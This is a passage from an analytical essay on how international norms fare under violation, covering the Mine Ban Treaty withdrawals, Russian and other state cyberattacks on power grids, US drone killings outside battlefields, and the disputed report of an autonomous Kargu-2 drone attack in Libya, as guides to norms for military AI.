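A government that withdraws from the treaty with proper notice keeps its promise, and other governments know what to expect. A secret violation is more dishonest and, in this case, has been more deadly, because the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor does not list any of the five countries that left as laying mines.

Even so, the withdrawals have probably done more lasting damage to the norm than the violations by Angola and Yemen. Angola stopped laying mines when its war ended, and Yemen's new government admitted that the old one had broken the rule. The five withdrawing governments have declared that they no longer accept the ban, which is a clear case of validity contestation. Because all five had condemned Russia's use of mines, other worried governments can cite their example without embarrassment. New factories and stockpiles may also outlast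 the threat that justified them. The damage is limited so far. No sixth country has left, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined since the start of 2025, bringing membership to 162.

Ukraine's suspension could prove worse than either. Ukraine disputes only whether the ban applies during this war, so its argument looks like applicatory contestation. But if other members accept that argument, any government that comes under attack could suspend the treaty, and the ban would bind mainly countries at peace.

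## State cyberattacks on power grids and other civilian services

Cyberattacks are a closer guide to military AI than chemical weapons or landmines are. For both cyberattacks and military AI, the rules are voluntary, states keep their tools secret, and much of the evidence consists of code and logs that few outsiders can examine. The Mine Ban Treaty, by contrast, is binding, and an expert can sometimes judge from a photograph how long a mine has been in the ground.

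### Stuxnet

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It changed the centrifuges' speed while sending normal readings to the control room. By outside estimates, Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures as confirmation that the United States and Israel were responsible, but neither government has formally admitted responsibility.

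Stuxnet violated no norm on cyberattacks, because states had not yet agreed on any. The older law on the use of force did apply, but the experts working on the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law covers cyber operations, disagreed about whether Stuxnet was serious enough to justify self-defence (Efrony and Shany, *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, 2018). Iran admitted only minor damage and did not pursue the legal question.

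The attack showed that a state could wreck another's machinery with software and face no diplomatic consequences. Iran may have learned from it. In August 2012, the Shamoon virus wiped tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and American officials blamed Iran. In an internal document from April 2013, which Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency (NSA) noted that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack a few months before Shamoon, and that Iran had shown a clear ability to learn from others' actions. This is unusually direct evidence that one attack can set a precedent for another, although it comes from an adversary's intelligence service, and Iran also had reason to want revenge.

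Russia probably learned less from Stuxnet. Hackers had already flooded Estonian websites with traffic in 2007 and Georgian ones in 2008, and both countries' governments blamed Moscow. A government could also have cited Stuxnet as an example of restraint, because the worm infected many thousands of computers but physically damaged only equipment set up like that at Natanz.

### The eleven norms of 2015

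In June 2015, experts from 20 countries, including Russia, China, the United States and Israel, agreed on eleven norms for states' use of information technology. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) describes them as voluntary and non-binding.

Under norm (f), the most important one here, states should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. Under two other norms, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts, and they should not attack the emergency teams that repair networks or use their own teams to attack others.

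The remaining eight norms ask states to:

- cooperate to make information technology more secure;
- consider all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard attribution is;
- help each other to prosecute criminals and terrorists;
- respect human rights online;
- protect their own critical infrastructure;
- respond to requests for help from states under attack;
- keep supply chains secure and try to stop malicious tools from spreading;
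- encourage people to report software flaws.

Norm (f) has a large gap because it covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", and governments disagree about what the law forbids in cyberspace. The experts also left critical infrastructure undefined and invited each state to say what it considers critical, though any government would very likely include its power grid.

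On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. In 2021, every UN member endorsed the norms, which made them "politically binding", according to CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*. By then, Russia had violated norm (f) several times.

### Two blackouts and NotPetya

The first violation came on 23 December, the day of the General Assembly's resolution. Hackers who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies took over the operators' computers and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also jammed a call centre with bogus calls and wiped computers to slow the repairs. Engineers restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

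Almost exactly a year later, the same group cut power to part of Kyiv. Security companies call the group Sandworm, and Western governments identify it as Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. At a preset time, its new malware, Industroyer, used the grid's own communication protocols to send commands to the breakers. People had done this by hand in the first attack, which is why *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) excludes that attack from a list of autonomous cyberattacks.

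In June 2017, Sandworm hid a program called NotPetya in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many Ukrainian firms used for their taxes. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It disabled Ukrainian banks, ministries and hospitals, then spread abroad through company networks, reaching the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, among others. It spread partly by using a stolen NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The NSA had reportedly kept that flaw secret for years, which is hard to reconcile with the norm on reporting flaws.

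Norm (f) covers only intentional damage, and the harm NotPetya caused outside Ukraine may have been an accident. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that nobody has documented who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine. A similar dispute could follow if an autonomous weapon hit an unintended target.

| Attack | Damage | Time until Western governments formally blamed Russia | Main penalties |
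|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | 50 months | EU sanctions in July 2020, US charges in October 2020 |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's power lost for about an hour | 38 months | The same |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | About $10 billion in 65 countries | Almost 8 months | US sanctions in March 2018, then the same |

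Ukraine quickly blamed Russia for the blackouts and for NotPetya. Other governments took years to blame Russia for the blackouts, which hurt only Ukrainians, but months to blame it for NotPetya, which cost Western companies large sums. Tezcür and Horschig found a similar pattern in reactions to gas attacks.

The penalties were so light that the three attacks went largely unpunished. The United States had already sanctioned the GRU over its interference in the 2016 American election, so new sanctions added little. The six officers whom American prosecutors charged in October 2020 were in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. The EU froze any assets Unit 74455 had in Europe.

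### Why governments rarely called the attacks illegal

Russia denied responsibility but did not argue that states are allowed to cut power to each other's cities. Its accusers seldom said which rule it had broken.

Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany, two Israeli legal scholars, examined eleven cases of cyber operations that followed the publication of the first Tallinn Manual in 2013, looking for signs that governments accepted the manual's rules. They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to do so. They also found "uneven interest" among states in making the law more certain. Governments that had suffered an attack usually called it a crime or irresponsible behaviour and did not accuse anyone of breaching international law.

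The American response to Iranian attacks on US banks was typical. Between late 2011 and 2013, hackers flooded the banks' websites with so much traffic that customers could not log in. The United States asked other countries for help in blocking the traffic, and in 2016 it charged seven Iranians with computer crimes. The head of the FBI promised that such indictments would "change behavior".

A government with its own hackers has a reason to avoid legal arguments, since any rule it states will also apply to its operations. Some governments would not disclose how they judge an attack. In 2014 Admiral Michael Rogers, the nominee to lead US Cyber Command, told senators that the criteria for assessing events in cyberspace were classified, so other states could not learn from them where the limit was. Rogers expected other countries to apply different thresholds for what counts as a use of force.

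A new group of UN experts failed to agree on clearer rules in June 2017, the month of NotPetya, partly because its members disagreed over whether the laws of war and the right to self-defence apply to cyber operations. According to Carnegie Endowment (2018), governments then turned from discussing rules to holding attackers to account.

### What public accusations can achieve

Naming a culprit requires little of the accuser and is often the only response that allies can agree on. In *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020), political scientist Martha Finnemore and law professor Duncan Hollis found that accused states either denied the charge or declined to comment, and did not change their behaviour.

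Finnemore and Hollis think shaming fails in cyberspace because it needs a settled norm to appeal to, and the norms there are often unclear, particularly between rival blocs. A government accused of torture, by contrast, knows that torture is forbidden and has to deny the facts or reinterpret the rule. But an accusation can also help to create a norm. The accuser makes an "opening bid" by telling other states that it wants everyone to stop the conduct, and they may accept the proposal, narrow it or reject it. If states make enough similar accusations for long enough, governments may come to treat the proposed norm as law. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* uses data on accusations since 2000 and similarly suggests that they can gradually shape what states regard as acceptable.

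The opening-bid argument fits NotPetya better than the blackouts. In February 2018, several governments jointly blamed Russia for NotPetya, making clear that they objected to indiscriminate malware. By the time of the first blackout, other governments had accepted a relevant norm and could have cited it within weeks, but they said almost nothing in public. Sandworm attacked the grid again a year later.

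Others must also believe an accusation for it to build a norm. Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell, wants international law to require governments to publish enough evidence for outsiders to check their accusations against other states. Intelligence agencies tend to resist this because publication can reveal how they obtained the evidence. Formal models show that doubt about who carried out an attack also weakens deterrence.

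### Indictments, sanctions and later attacks

Nobody has convincingly measured how much indictments and sanctions reduce state cyberattacks. Between 2013 and May 2019, the United States charged 93 foreign nationals in 24 cases of state-linked hacking and online influence operations, according to Carnegie Endowment (2019). The same report lists aims for the indictments besides deterrence, such as supporting new norms. In 2019, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the state groups named in the indictments showed no sign of slowing down, according to TechTarget. But the company could not know how active the groups would have been without the charges.

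Sandworm itself tried to black out part of Ukraine again in April 2022, eighteen months after American prosecutors charged its officers. It used an updated version of Industroyer, and Ukrainian defenders stopped the attack. Russia had already launched a full-scale invasion by then, so the threat of an American trial could hardly have mattered to the unit's commanders.

Sanctions have a similar record. RUSI, a British defence think tank, gathered officials and security experts to assess them. Help Net Security's *Sanctions won’t stop cyberattacks, but they can still “bite”* reports that participants thought sanctions could make attacks slower and more expensive, but that asset freezes and travel bans seldom deter intelligence officers. They also thought late sanctions were mostly symbolic. These are informed opinions rather than measurements of sanctions' effects. The EU has been slow partly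 because all 27 members must approve each name. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals* says the EU listed only 17 people and four organisations between 2019 and RUSI's report.

Research on sanctions also has a selection problem. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions*, for example, covers only cases in which a government imposed sanctions. Such a sample omits attacks that the threat of sanctions prevented and includes no unpunished attacks for comparison.

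The best evidence that pressure can reduce state hacking concerns theft rather than sabotage. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets, and in 2015 it prepared sanctions. That September, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal business secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye counted more than 60 intrusions a month by suspected Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than ten by mid-2016. American pressure was probably only one cause, because the decline began in 2014, before the agreement, and Xi was also reorganising the Chinese military. China's restraint did not last, and HCSS (2021), a Dutch think tank, concludes that China had less incentive to keep the agreement once relations with the United States soured.

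Lucas Kello, a political scientist at Oxford, calls the general situation a "glaring punishment problem" in *Cyber legalism* (2021). The agreement with China suggests that the problem can be eased if the accused state wants something from the accuser. After 2014, and especially after 2022, Western governments had little left to offer Russia or withhold from it.

### Hidden access and wartime attacks

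In February 2024, American agencies warned that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a future crisis. It was hard to trace because it mostly used tools already on the victims' computers. China denies involvement.

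Volt Typhoon may not have violated norm (f), since it had damaged nothing. The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether planting malware in another country's systems violates its sovereignty. The United States is also poorly placed to object, because it had put malware in Russia's power grid as a warning, according to a 2019 New York Times report. If China and the United States both treat hidden access as normal, the practice could become the kind of norm Bode and Huelss describe, which armed forces create out of public view. Once a state used such access, it would be too late to discourage the preparations.

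Recent wars have made it harder to separate hacking from other attacks. An hour before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia in less than eleven weeks, far sooner than for the earlier attacks. Criminal gangs and activists have also taken part, with varying degrees of Russian state direction, according to Chatham House's *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (2026). Such proxies make it harder to show that a government ordered an attack.

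The United States is also suspected of a cyberattack on a power grid. After American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, President Donald Trump suggested that the United States had used its "expertise" to turn off the lights in Caracas. He did not say how. If hackers caused the blackout, the United States may have carried out the kind of attack for which it had charged Russian officers.

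### The attack on Poland

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. In August, Poland's computer emergency response team reported that the hackers had also targeted a second heating plant in December (CERT Polska, 2026). The British government says the attack failed but could have left 500,000 people without electricity in midwinter.

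Investigators agreed that Russia was responsible but disagreed about which agency was involved. CERT Polska blamed a group with links to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos instead blamed Sandworm, which belongs to the GRU, with moderate confidence. The disagreement matters a lot when deciding which officers to sanction, though little when blaming the Russian state.

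The EU and Britain blamed Centre 16 for the attack on Poland on 13 July 2026, six and a half months after it happened, and coordinated their cyber sanctions for the first time. The EU listed nine people and four organisations, in its largest cyber package so far, according to EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026). Centre 16 was not among them, according to OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*. Britain listed 24 people and organisations, but ten of the people worked for a propaganda outlet, and the senior intelligence officers came from the GRU, not Centre 16, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. Little of the punishment therefore fell on Centre 16.

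The accusation did appeal more clearly to a norm than earlier ones had. NATO declared that Russia's activities "disregard agreed international norms of responsible state behavior in cyberspace", according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU imposes sanctions against Russian cyber war complex*. This is some evidence for Finnemore and Hollis's argument, because after years of accusations, the accusers had begun to cite the 2015 rules. By then, the attacks had reached a member of both NATO and the EU.

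One week later, the UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity, the Global Mechanism, opened its first full session in New York. Russia used it to press for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), published by a Russian association. Russia can call for stricter rules while facing accusations of breaking the existing ones because the forum has no power to judge anyone. Its mandate covers discussion of threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and training, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. The forum works by consensus, which Global Partners Digital (2026) warns could paralyse it. At its organisational session in March, members could not agree on an agenda. Its thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December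 2026.

### Restraint or lack of need

Defenders of the norm can point out that states have done little damage. The blackouts in Ukraine lasted hours, and no government has treated a cyberattack alone as the start of a war. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes the world before widespread AI as "remarkably *lacking* in damaging cyberattacks". It gives three reasons: investigators can often identify attackers from human habits in their work, American prosecutors can reach some of them abroad, and governments restrain their own hackers to avoid a diplomatic backlash. Identifying attackers may become harder if AI systems write more of the malware and leave fewer traces of those habits.

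These reasons apply better to criminals and to peacetime than to Russia's conduct in Ukraine. From October 2022, Russia destroyed much of Ukraine's power system with missiles and drones, so it was not generally reluctant to cut off civilians' electricity. Hacking stayed limited at least partly because explosives did more lasting damage.

Russia has been more careful with NATO countries, whose armies could respond. It attacked Ukraine's grid within months of accepting the 2015 norms, but a decade passed before the attempt on Poland's. The delay suggests that fear of retaliation held Russia back, and ten years of light penalties may have reduced that fear by the time of the attempt. Neither explanation is certain, because Poland was also a main supply route for weapons to Ukraine, which gave Russia a new motive, and no public record shows Russian officials weighing the likely penalty or citing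 an earlier attack as an excuse.

If states held back because they feared retaliation, they were following the much older rule against armed attack rather than norm (f), which was also meant to protect civilian services from less serious harm. The older rule would do less to restrain the use of military AI, because armies mostly use autonomous weapons in wars that have already begun.

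## Drone killings outside declared battlefields

The United States at first refused to discuss its drone killings, but later admitted them and argued that they were lawful. Other governments could then accept, reject or copy its legal arguments. Russia, by contrast, has denied using malware to cut off Ukraine's electricity.

In *Killing Norms Softly*, Banka and Quinn (2018) define a targeted killing as the deliberate killing, without an independent judicial process, of an identified person whom officials have chosen in advance. People chose the targets in the drone strikes described below.

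### The norm against assassination

In *Norms and Security*, Thomas traces the norm against assassinating foreign adversaries back to Roman times and argues that great powers upheld it because it reinforced their position. A weak state can hire a killer more easily than it can raise a large army.

Killing a foreign official outside an armed conflict will almost always break international law by violating the ban on the use of force, the official's human rights or another state's sovereignty, according to *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (2026), a Verfassungsblog article by Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta. But armies may attack enemy fighters in an armed conflict, so disputes about drone strikes are often about whether one exists.

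The United States also had its own ban on assassination, which President Gerald Ford issued by executive order in 1976 after a Senate inquiry condemned CIA plots against foreign leaders. The order did not define assassination, and officials have argued ever since about whether it covers killing terrorists.

For 25 years the order restrained the CIA. In the mid-1980s, President Ronald Reagan approved a plan to train Lebanese teams to kill militants, then dropped it after a prospective contractor set off an unapproved car bomb that killed 80 people. In 1998 President Bill Clinton authorised the CIA to capture Osama bin Laden and to kill him only if he resisted. A senior CIA officer later said he would have refused an order to kill bin Laden directly. But the norm was under strain well before anyone had armed a drone. Trenta's historical research shows that by 1986 the Reagan administration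 had developed legal and political means to kill terrorists despite the ban.

Before September 2001, only Israel had a regular programme of targeted killing, and the United States criticised it. In July 2001, Secretary of State Colin Powell expressed "distress and opposition" over Israel's killings of Palestinian militants. The American ambassador, Martin Indyk, called them extrajudicial and said his government was "very clearly on record as against targeted assassinations".

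### The Yemen strike of November 2002

Days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly gave the CIA broad authority to kill members of al-Qaeda. The first American drone killing outside a conventional battlefield came on 3 November 2002, when a CIA Predator drone fired a missile at a car in Marib province, Yemen. The missile killed six men, including Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, whom the United States suspected of involvement in the bombing of the warship USS Cole.

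Yemen had agreed to claim responsibility, and its officials suggested that explosives in the car had gone off by accident. Then Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, praised the operation on CNN.

Sweden's foreign minister, Anna Lindh, said that even if Yemen had consented, the attack was "a summary execution that violates human rights", according to Mail & Guardian's *US wages war by remote control* (2002). Amnesty International said the killings would be unlawful executions if the Americans had killed the men instead of arresting them when they posed no immediate threat. When reporters asked how the strike differed from Israel's strikes, the State Department's spokesman replied that policy on Israel "has not changed" and that the criticism of Israel was partly about the prospects for peace talks, according to Crimes of War (2002).

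Asma Jahangir, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote to Powell within two weeks and later reported that the strike was "a clear case of extrajudicial killing". The US government replied in April 2003 (US State Department, *Response to UNHCHR SR Report on Yemen Incident of 3 Nov 2002*, 2003). It would not comment on whether the allegations were accurate, but argued that it was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, that the laws of war therefore applied, and that neither Jahangir nor the UN Commission on Human Rights had the competence to examine the matter.

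The United States accepted that extrajudicial killing was wrong but denied that the strike was an example of it, a position known as applicatory contestation. There was little doubt about who had fired the missile, but establishing a violation was harder because Jahangir's finding was not binding and the United States rejected her authority.

The host government imposed the most tangible penalty. Yemen banned further drone strikes because Wolfowitz's disclosure had embarrassed it, according to the encyclopedia article *2002 Marib airstrike*. The United States does not appear to have resumed air attacks there until 2009. The ban may explain part of the gap, but the killing had also crippled al-Qaeda in Yemen for several years, which left fewer targets. Yemen had helped plan the strike, so it was objecting to the publicity rather than the killing.

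### How the strikes multiplied in partial secrecy

The next drone killing came in Pakistan in 2004, and Pakistan's government claimed responsibility for it. New America, a think tank, counted 48 strikes in Pakistan under Bush and 353 under President Barack Obama. It estimated that the strikes under Obama killed 1,934 to 3,094 people, including 129 to 162 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 563 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen during Obama's two terms. Both counts included "signature strikes", in which operators attacked people because of their behaviour without knowing who they were.

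Estimates varied widely because the government published so little. Alkarama's *USA* (2013), a human rights group's report on Yemen, gives only a range for the number of US military operations there since 2002, from 134 to 234. Obama's first press secretary later said he had orders not to acknowledge that the drone programme existed.

Banka and Quinn call this combination of official silence and public knowledge "quasi-secrecy". They describe four stages:

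1. The government secretly permits something it used to forbid.
2. Journalists report it, and officials refuse to confirm or deny it.
3. Officials leak favourable details but keep the programme classified.
4. If opposition stays weak, the government admits the practice and defends it with selected facts.

The fourth stage came in April 2012, when Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, said plainly that the United States conducted targeted strikes against al-Qaeda members. By then Americans had been reading about the strikes for years, and a poll that year found 83% support for Obama's policy. The administration did not publish casualty figures until July 2016. Its figures were much lower than those of outside groups, but the public reaction was muted.

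The sequence fits Banka and Quinn's argument, but it does not show how much the secrecy mattered. Americans might have supported an openly declared programme too, since it killed people they feared and put no American pilots at risk. Banka and Quinn say only that quasi-secrecy can work, and they doubt that either administration planned it from the start. They also focus mainly on the norm inside the United States. Foreign governments had less reason to be persuaded by favourable leaks to American newspapers.

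*How Norms Die*, by the philosopher Christopher Kutz, suggests why the domestic ban gave way so fast. Kutz thinks that limits on force are safest with professionals who expect to act consistently over many years, such as military lawyers, but that in a democracy a frightened public and politicians who invoke the public interest can overrule these professionals. The CIA's change of position after September 11 supports his view. A week before the attacks, its director, George Tenet, reportedly said it would be "a terrible mistake" for the agency to operate armed drones, but on 15 September he was briefing Bush's advisers on them.

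### The legal arguments

Successive US administrations have relied on three main arguments to justify these killings. The first, from 2002, is that the United States is in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and its allies wherever they are. If so, it may lawfully kill their fighters without first showing that each one is about to attack.

The second is self-defence against an "imminent" threat. The classic test comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming". In 2011 Brennan called for a "more flexible understanding" of imminence because terrorists give less warning than armies do. A later Justice Department paper concluded that the government did not need clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future, so under its reading a leader of al-Qaeda could pose an imminent threat even when he was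 not taking part in an attack.

Currier (2023) argues in *After Action* that American attempts to widen the definition of imminence mostly failed before the 2000s, then succeeded through drone strikes and careful legal argument. Article 36 (2018), a British group that campaigns on weapons, objected that some states were acting as though more permissive rules applied to drones.

The third argument is the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a state may use force against an armed group in another country without that country's consent if it will not or cannot stop the group itself. The United States invoked the doctrine at the UN in 2014 to justify air strikes in Syria. Australia, Canada and Turkey used similar reasoning for their operations there, while Mexico and Brazil have criticised the doctrine. Critics worry that the attacking state usually decides for itself whether the other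 country has done enough.

These arguments narrowed the norm without rejecting it. One official told a journalist that the self-defence exemption was "a legal fabrication to save face", which let the administration say that the assassination ban still applied. Robert Grenier, a former head of counterterrorism at the CIA, acknowledged that officials had come to regard killings as self-defence that they would earlier have called assassinations.

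### The limits of 2013 and their loosening

In May 2013, Obama announced limits on strikes outside areas of active hostilities. A target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and officials had to be nearly certain that no civilian would die. Strikes in Pakistan had already fallen from 128 in 2010 to about 50 in 2012, by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count, so the limits cannot explain the whole decline.

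The limits were only presidential policy, so the next president could change them. In 2017 Donald Trump's administration dropped the requirement that a target pose an imminent threat and reduced White House review of individual strikes. In 2019 Trump revoked an order to publish annual civilian casualty figures for strikes outside war zones. President Joe Biden tightened the rules in 2022, and Trump's second administration reportedly loosened them again in 2025.

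### New kinds of target

On 3 January 2020, an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the commander of Iran's Quds Force, near Baghdad airport. Earlier drone strikes had killed suspected terrorists, but Soleimani was a senior official of a recognised state. *Moralities of Drone Violence* shows that the United States gave mixed reasons for the strike. The Defense Department said Soleimani was planning attacks on Americans and also blamed him for hundreds of past deaths. Trump said the strike would "deliver American justice".

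Britain, France and Germany responded to the killing of Qassem Soleimani with a joint statement about regional stability that did not mention it. Agnès Callamard, then the UN rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, concluded that the killing was unlawful. Iran retaliated by firing missiles at bases in Iraq, which left more than 100 American soldiers with brain injuries. Most of the punishment came from the state that had been harmed, as it did when Thailand punished Cambodia over landmines.

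On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to Verfassungsblog, neither country had directly killed a sitting head of state before, and both justified the killing mainly by citing his record, without offering a credible legal basis. They could argue that he was a lawful target in the war that began that day, although the opening attack may have been illegal. Duroy and Trenta think the bigger change is that the governments took public pride in the killing. Cold War leaders had hidden their plots, and later ones claimed self-defence, which at least implied that assassination was wrong.

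The United States extended the practice to alleged drug boats, first in the Caribbean in September 2025 and later in the Pacific. By early December 2026, the campaign had killed at least 248 people, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). The 73rd disclosed strike, on 30 November, killed six people, and the military did not give their names or nationalities, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026).

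The US administration says it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels that it has designated as terrorist organisations. It also claims self-defence and has a classified legal opinion from the Justice Department, according to *The U.S. Has Now Killed More Than 200 People in Ongoing Spree* (Turse, 2025). Many legal experts and some members of Congress from both parties call the strikes on suspected drug boats extrajudicial killings, because the military may not deliberately attack civilians, even suspected criminals, who pose no imminent threat of violence. American forces used to stop such boats and arrest the crews.

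The boat strikes are the clearest sign of a precedent effect in this case, though the United States was following its own precedent. The administration applied to smuggling the armed-conflict argument that its predecessors had developed for use against al-Qaeda, which had killed almost 3,000 people in one day. Without that precedent, it might still have ordered the strikes and found another justification.

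### What other governments' silence meant

In customary law, a state's silence can count as acceptance of a practice, but only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The partial secrecy of American drone strikes made it hard to judge whether these conditions were met. When Pakistan claimed an American strike as its own and the United States said nothing, other governments had no official act to protest. Many European governments also relied on American intelligence, which may have given them another reason to stay silent.

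Other governments' silence did not mean that they agreed. Brennan claimed in 2011 that more of America's partners were accepting a broader idea of imminence, but Michael Hayden, who had run the CIA under Bush, said that no government agreed with the American legal rationale "except for Afghanistan and maybe Israel". The European Parliament spoke out in 2014, voting 534 to 49 for a resolution that called on EU countries to oppose unlawful targeted killings.

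Duroy and Trenta argue that each muted reaction made the next killing politically easier. Over time, the targets became more prominent and the legal explanations thinner, which supports their argument. However, no published record shows American officials deciding on a strike because allies had stayed quiet about an earlier one. The United States' military superiority and fear of terrorism probably mattered more.

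There is better evidence that Israel's example helped the United States. Bush administration officials privately admitted that their policy rested on the same legal rationale as Israel's. In 2002 Anthony D'Amato, an American law professor, said that killing a terrorist in another country would once have been questionable, "but not after so many Israeli-Palestinian episodes". Israel had faced repeated American criticism but no serious American penalty. The United States was responding to the September 11 attacks, but Israel's practice made that response easier to defend.

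### Did other states imitate the United States?

In *When the Whole World Has Drones*, the journalist Kristin Roberts warned that other countries would follow American precedents as their technology caught up. Drone killings did spread, and the table lists some early cases.

| Country | Early drone killings | Location | Main public justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | August 2015, a British member of Islamic State | Syria | Self-defence against planned attacks |
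| Pakistan | September 2015, three suspected militants | Its own territory | Domestic security |
| Nigeria | Early 2016, Boko Haram fighters | Its own territory | Domestic security |
| Turkey | From about 2018, members of the Kurdish group PKK | Iraq | Self-defence |
| Iran | September 2022, members of Kurdish opposition groups | Iraq | Self-defence |

None of these justifications depended on American precedent. Pakistan and Nigeria were fighting insurgents at home, which required no new theory of self-defence. Turkey had bombed the PKK in Iraq with crewed aircraft for decades. Access to drones explains these three countries' move to drone strikes at least as well as imitation does. Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* describes how weapons once held mainly by powerful states became widely available.

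The evidence of imitation is stronger for Britain. In 2017 its attorney general adopted a broad test of imminence that the Obama administration had endorsed the year before, and Australia's did the same a few months later. The test came from an article by a former British legal adviser, so Britain did not simply copy an American idea. Still, the spread of drones alone cannot explain why close allies adopted a similar interpretation of the law.

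A state that has drones and a precedent for using them to kill people abroad may still hold back, as China did. A senior Chinese police official said in 2013 that officers had considered using a drone to kill Naw Kham, a drug lord hiding in Myanmar whom China blamed for the murder of 13 sailors. But they had orders to take him alive, and they caught him in Laos.

Fisk and Ramos's *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2014) describes preventive self-defence as a cascading norm, which spreads rapidly once enough states adopt it. The British and Australian decisions fit that description, but the norm has spread more slowly and unevenly than a cascade would. *Membership has its privileges*, a 2022 paper, argued that the society of states acted as a "firewall", because governments still used targeted killing only against armed groups outside that society. Soleimani's death was hard to reconcile with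 this argument, and Khamenei's is harder. The firewall has held better among other countries than for the United States and Israel.

In *Friction, not Erosion* (2017), Mathias Großklaus argues that the rule against assassination combines ideas about state sovereignty with liberal values, and that governments can use one to reinterpret the other. For example, sovereignty protects a foreign general from attack, but a government can appeal to the rights of his victims to present killing him as justice. This account, which he offers in place of simple erosion, explains why American officials could keep condemning assassination while killing more people. It explains less well why the practice changed within days in September 2001, since the tension between those ideas was already centuries old.

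## Reported autonomous attacks in Libya and Ukraine

Unlike in the American drone strikes, software may have chosen the targets of attacks in Libya in 2020 and Ukraine in 2024. Journalists and analysts have described each case as possibly the first in which a machine chose whom to attack, but nobody has proved that a machine made that choice in either one.

### What UN experts reported about Libya

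At the start of 2020, Libya's UN-backed Government of National Accord was fighting the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar for control of Tripoli. Turkey supported the government, while the United Arab Emirates and Russia supported Haftar. All three countries were violating a UN arms embargo, and a panel of independent experts investigated such violations for the Security Council.

In a 548-page report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described an offensive that the Tripoli government announced on 27 March 2020. Its account of the fighting mentions autonomous weapons in only two paragraphs. The Panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that circles over an area, then dives at a target and explodes.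 According to the Panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

The word "or" leaves unclear which kind of drone carried out any given attack. A weapon that can attack without a data link may not have done so, and the Kargu-2 also has a manual mode, as KPBS (2021) noted. The Panel named no victim, and the phrase "significant casualties", which appears soon afterwards, seems to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. In June 2021, Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the Panel had not established whether the drones killed anyone.

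The reported attack is usually dated to March 2020, when the offensive began, but that date is uncertain too. The Panel gave no date for an autonomous attack and recorded identifying the Kargu-2 in Libya only on 27 May. In a footnote, the Panel attributes its account of the fighting to confidential military sources, UN staff, published studies, social media and its own analysis, but it does not link any of these to the claim about programming.

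STM, the state-owned company that makes the Kargu-2, has said the drone uses machine learning to select and engage targets, according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. After the UN report attracted attention, STM's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. This leaves open whether an operator approves each target, because pressing the button could either approve an attack on one truck or start a search for any truck.

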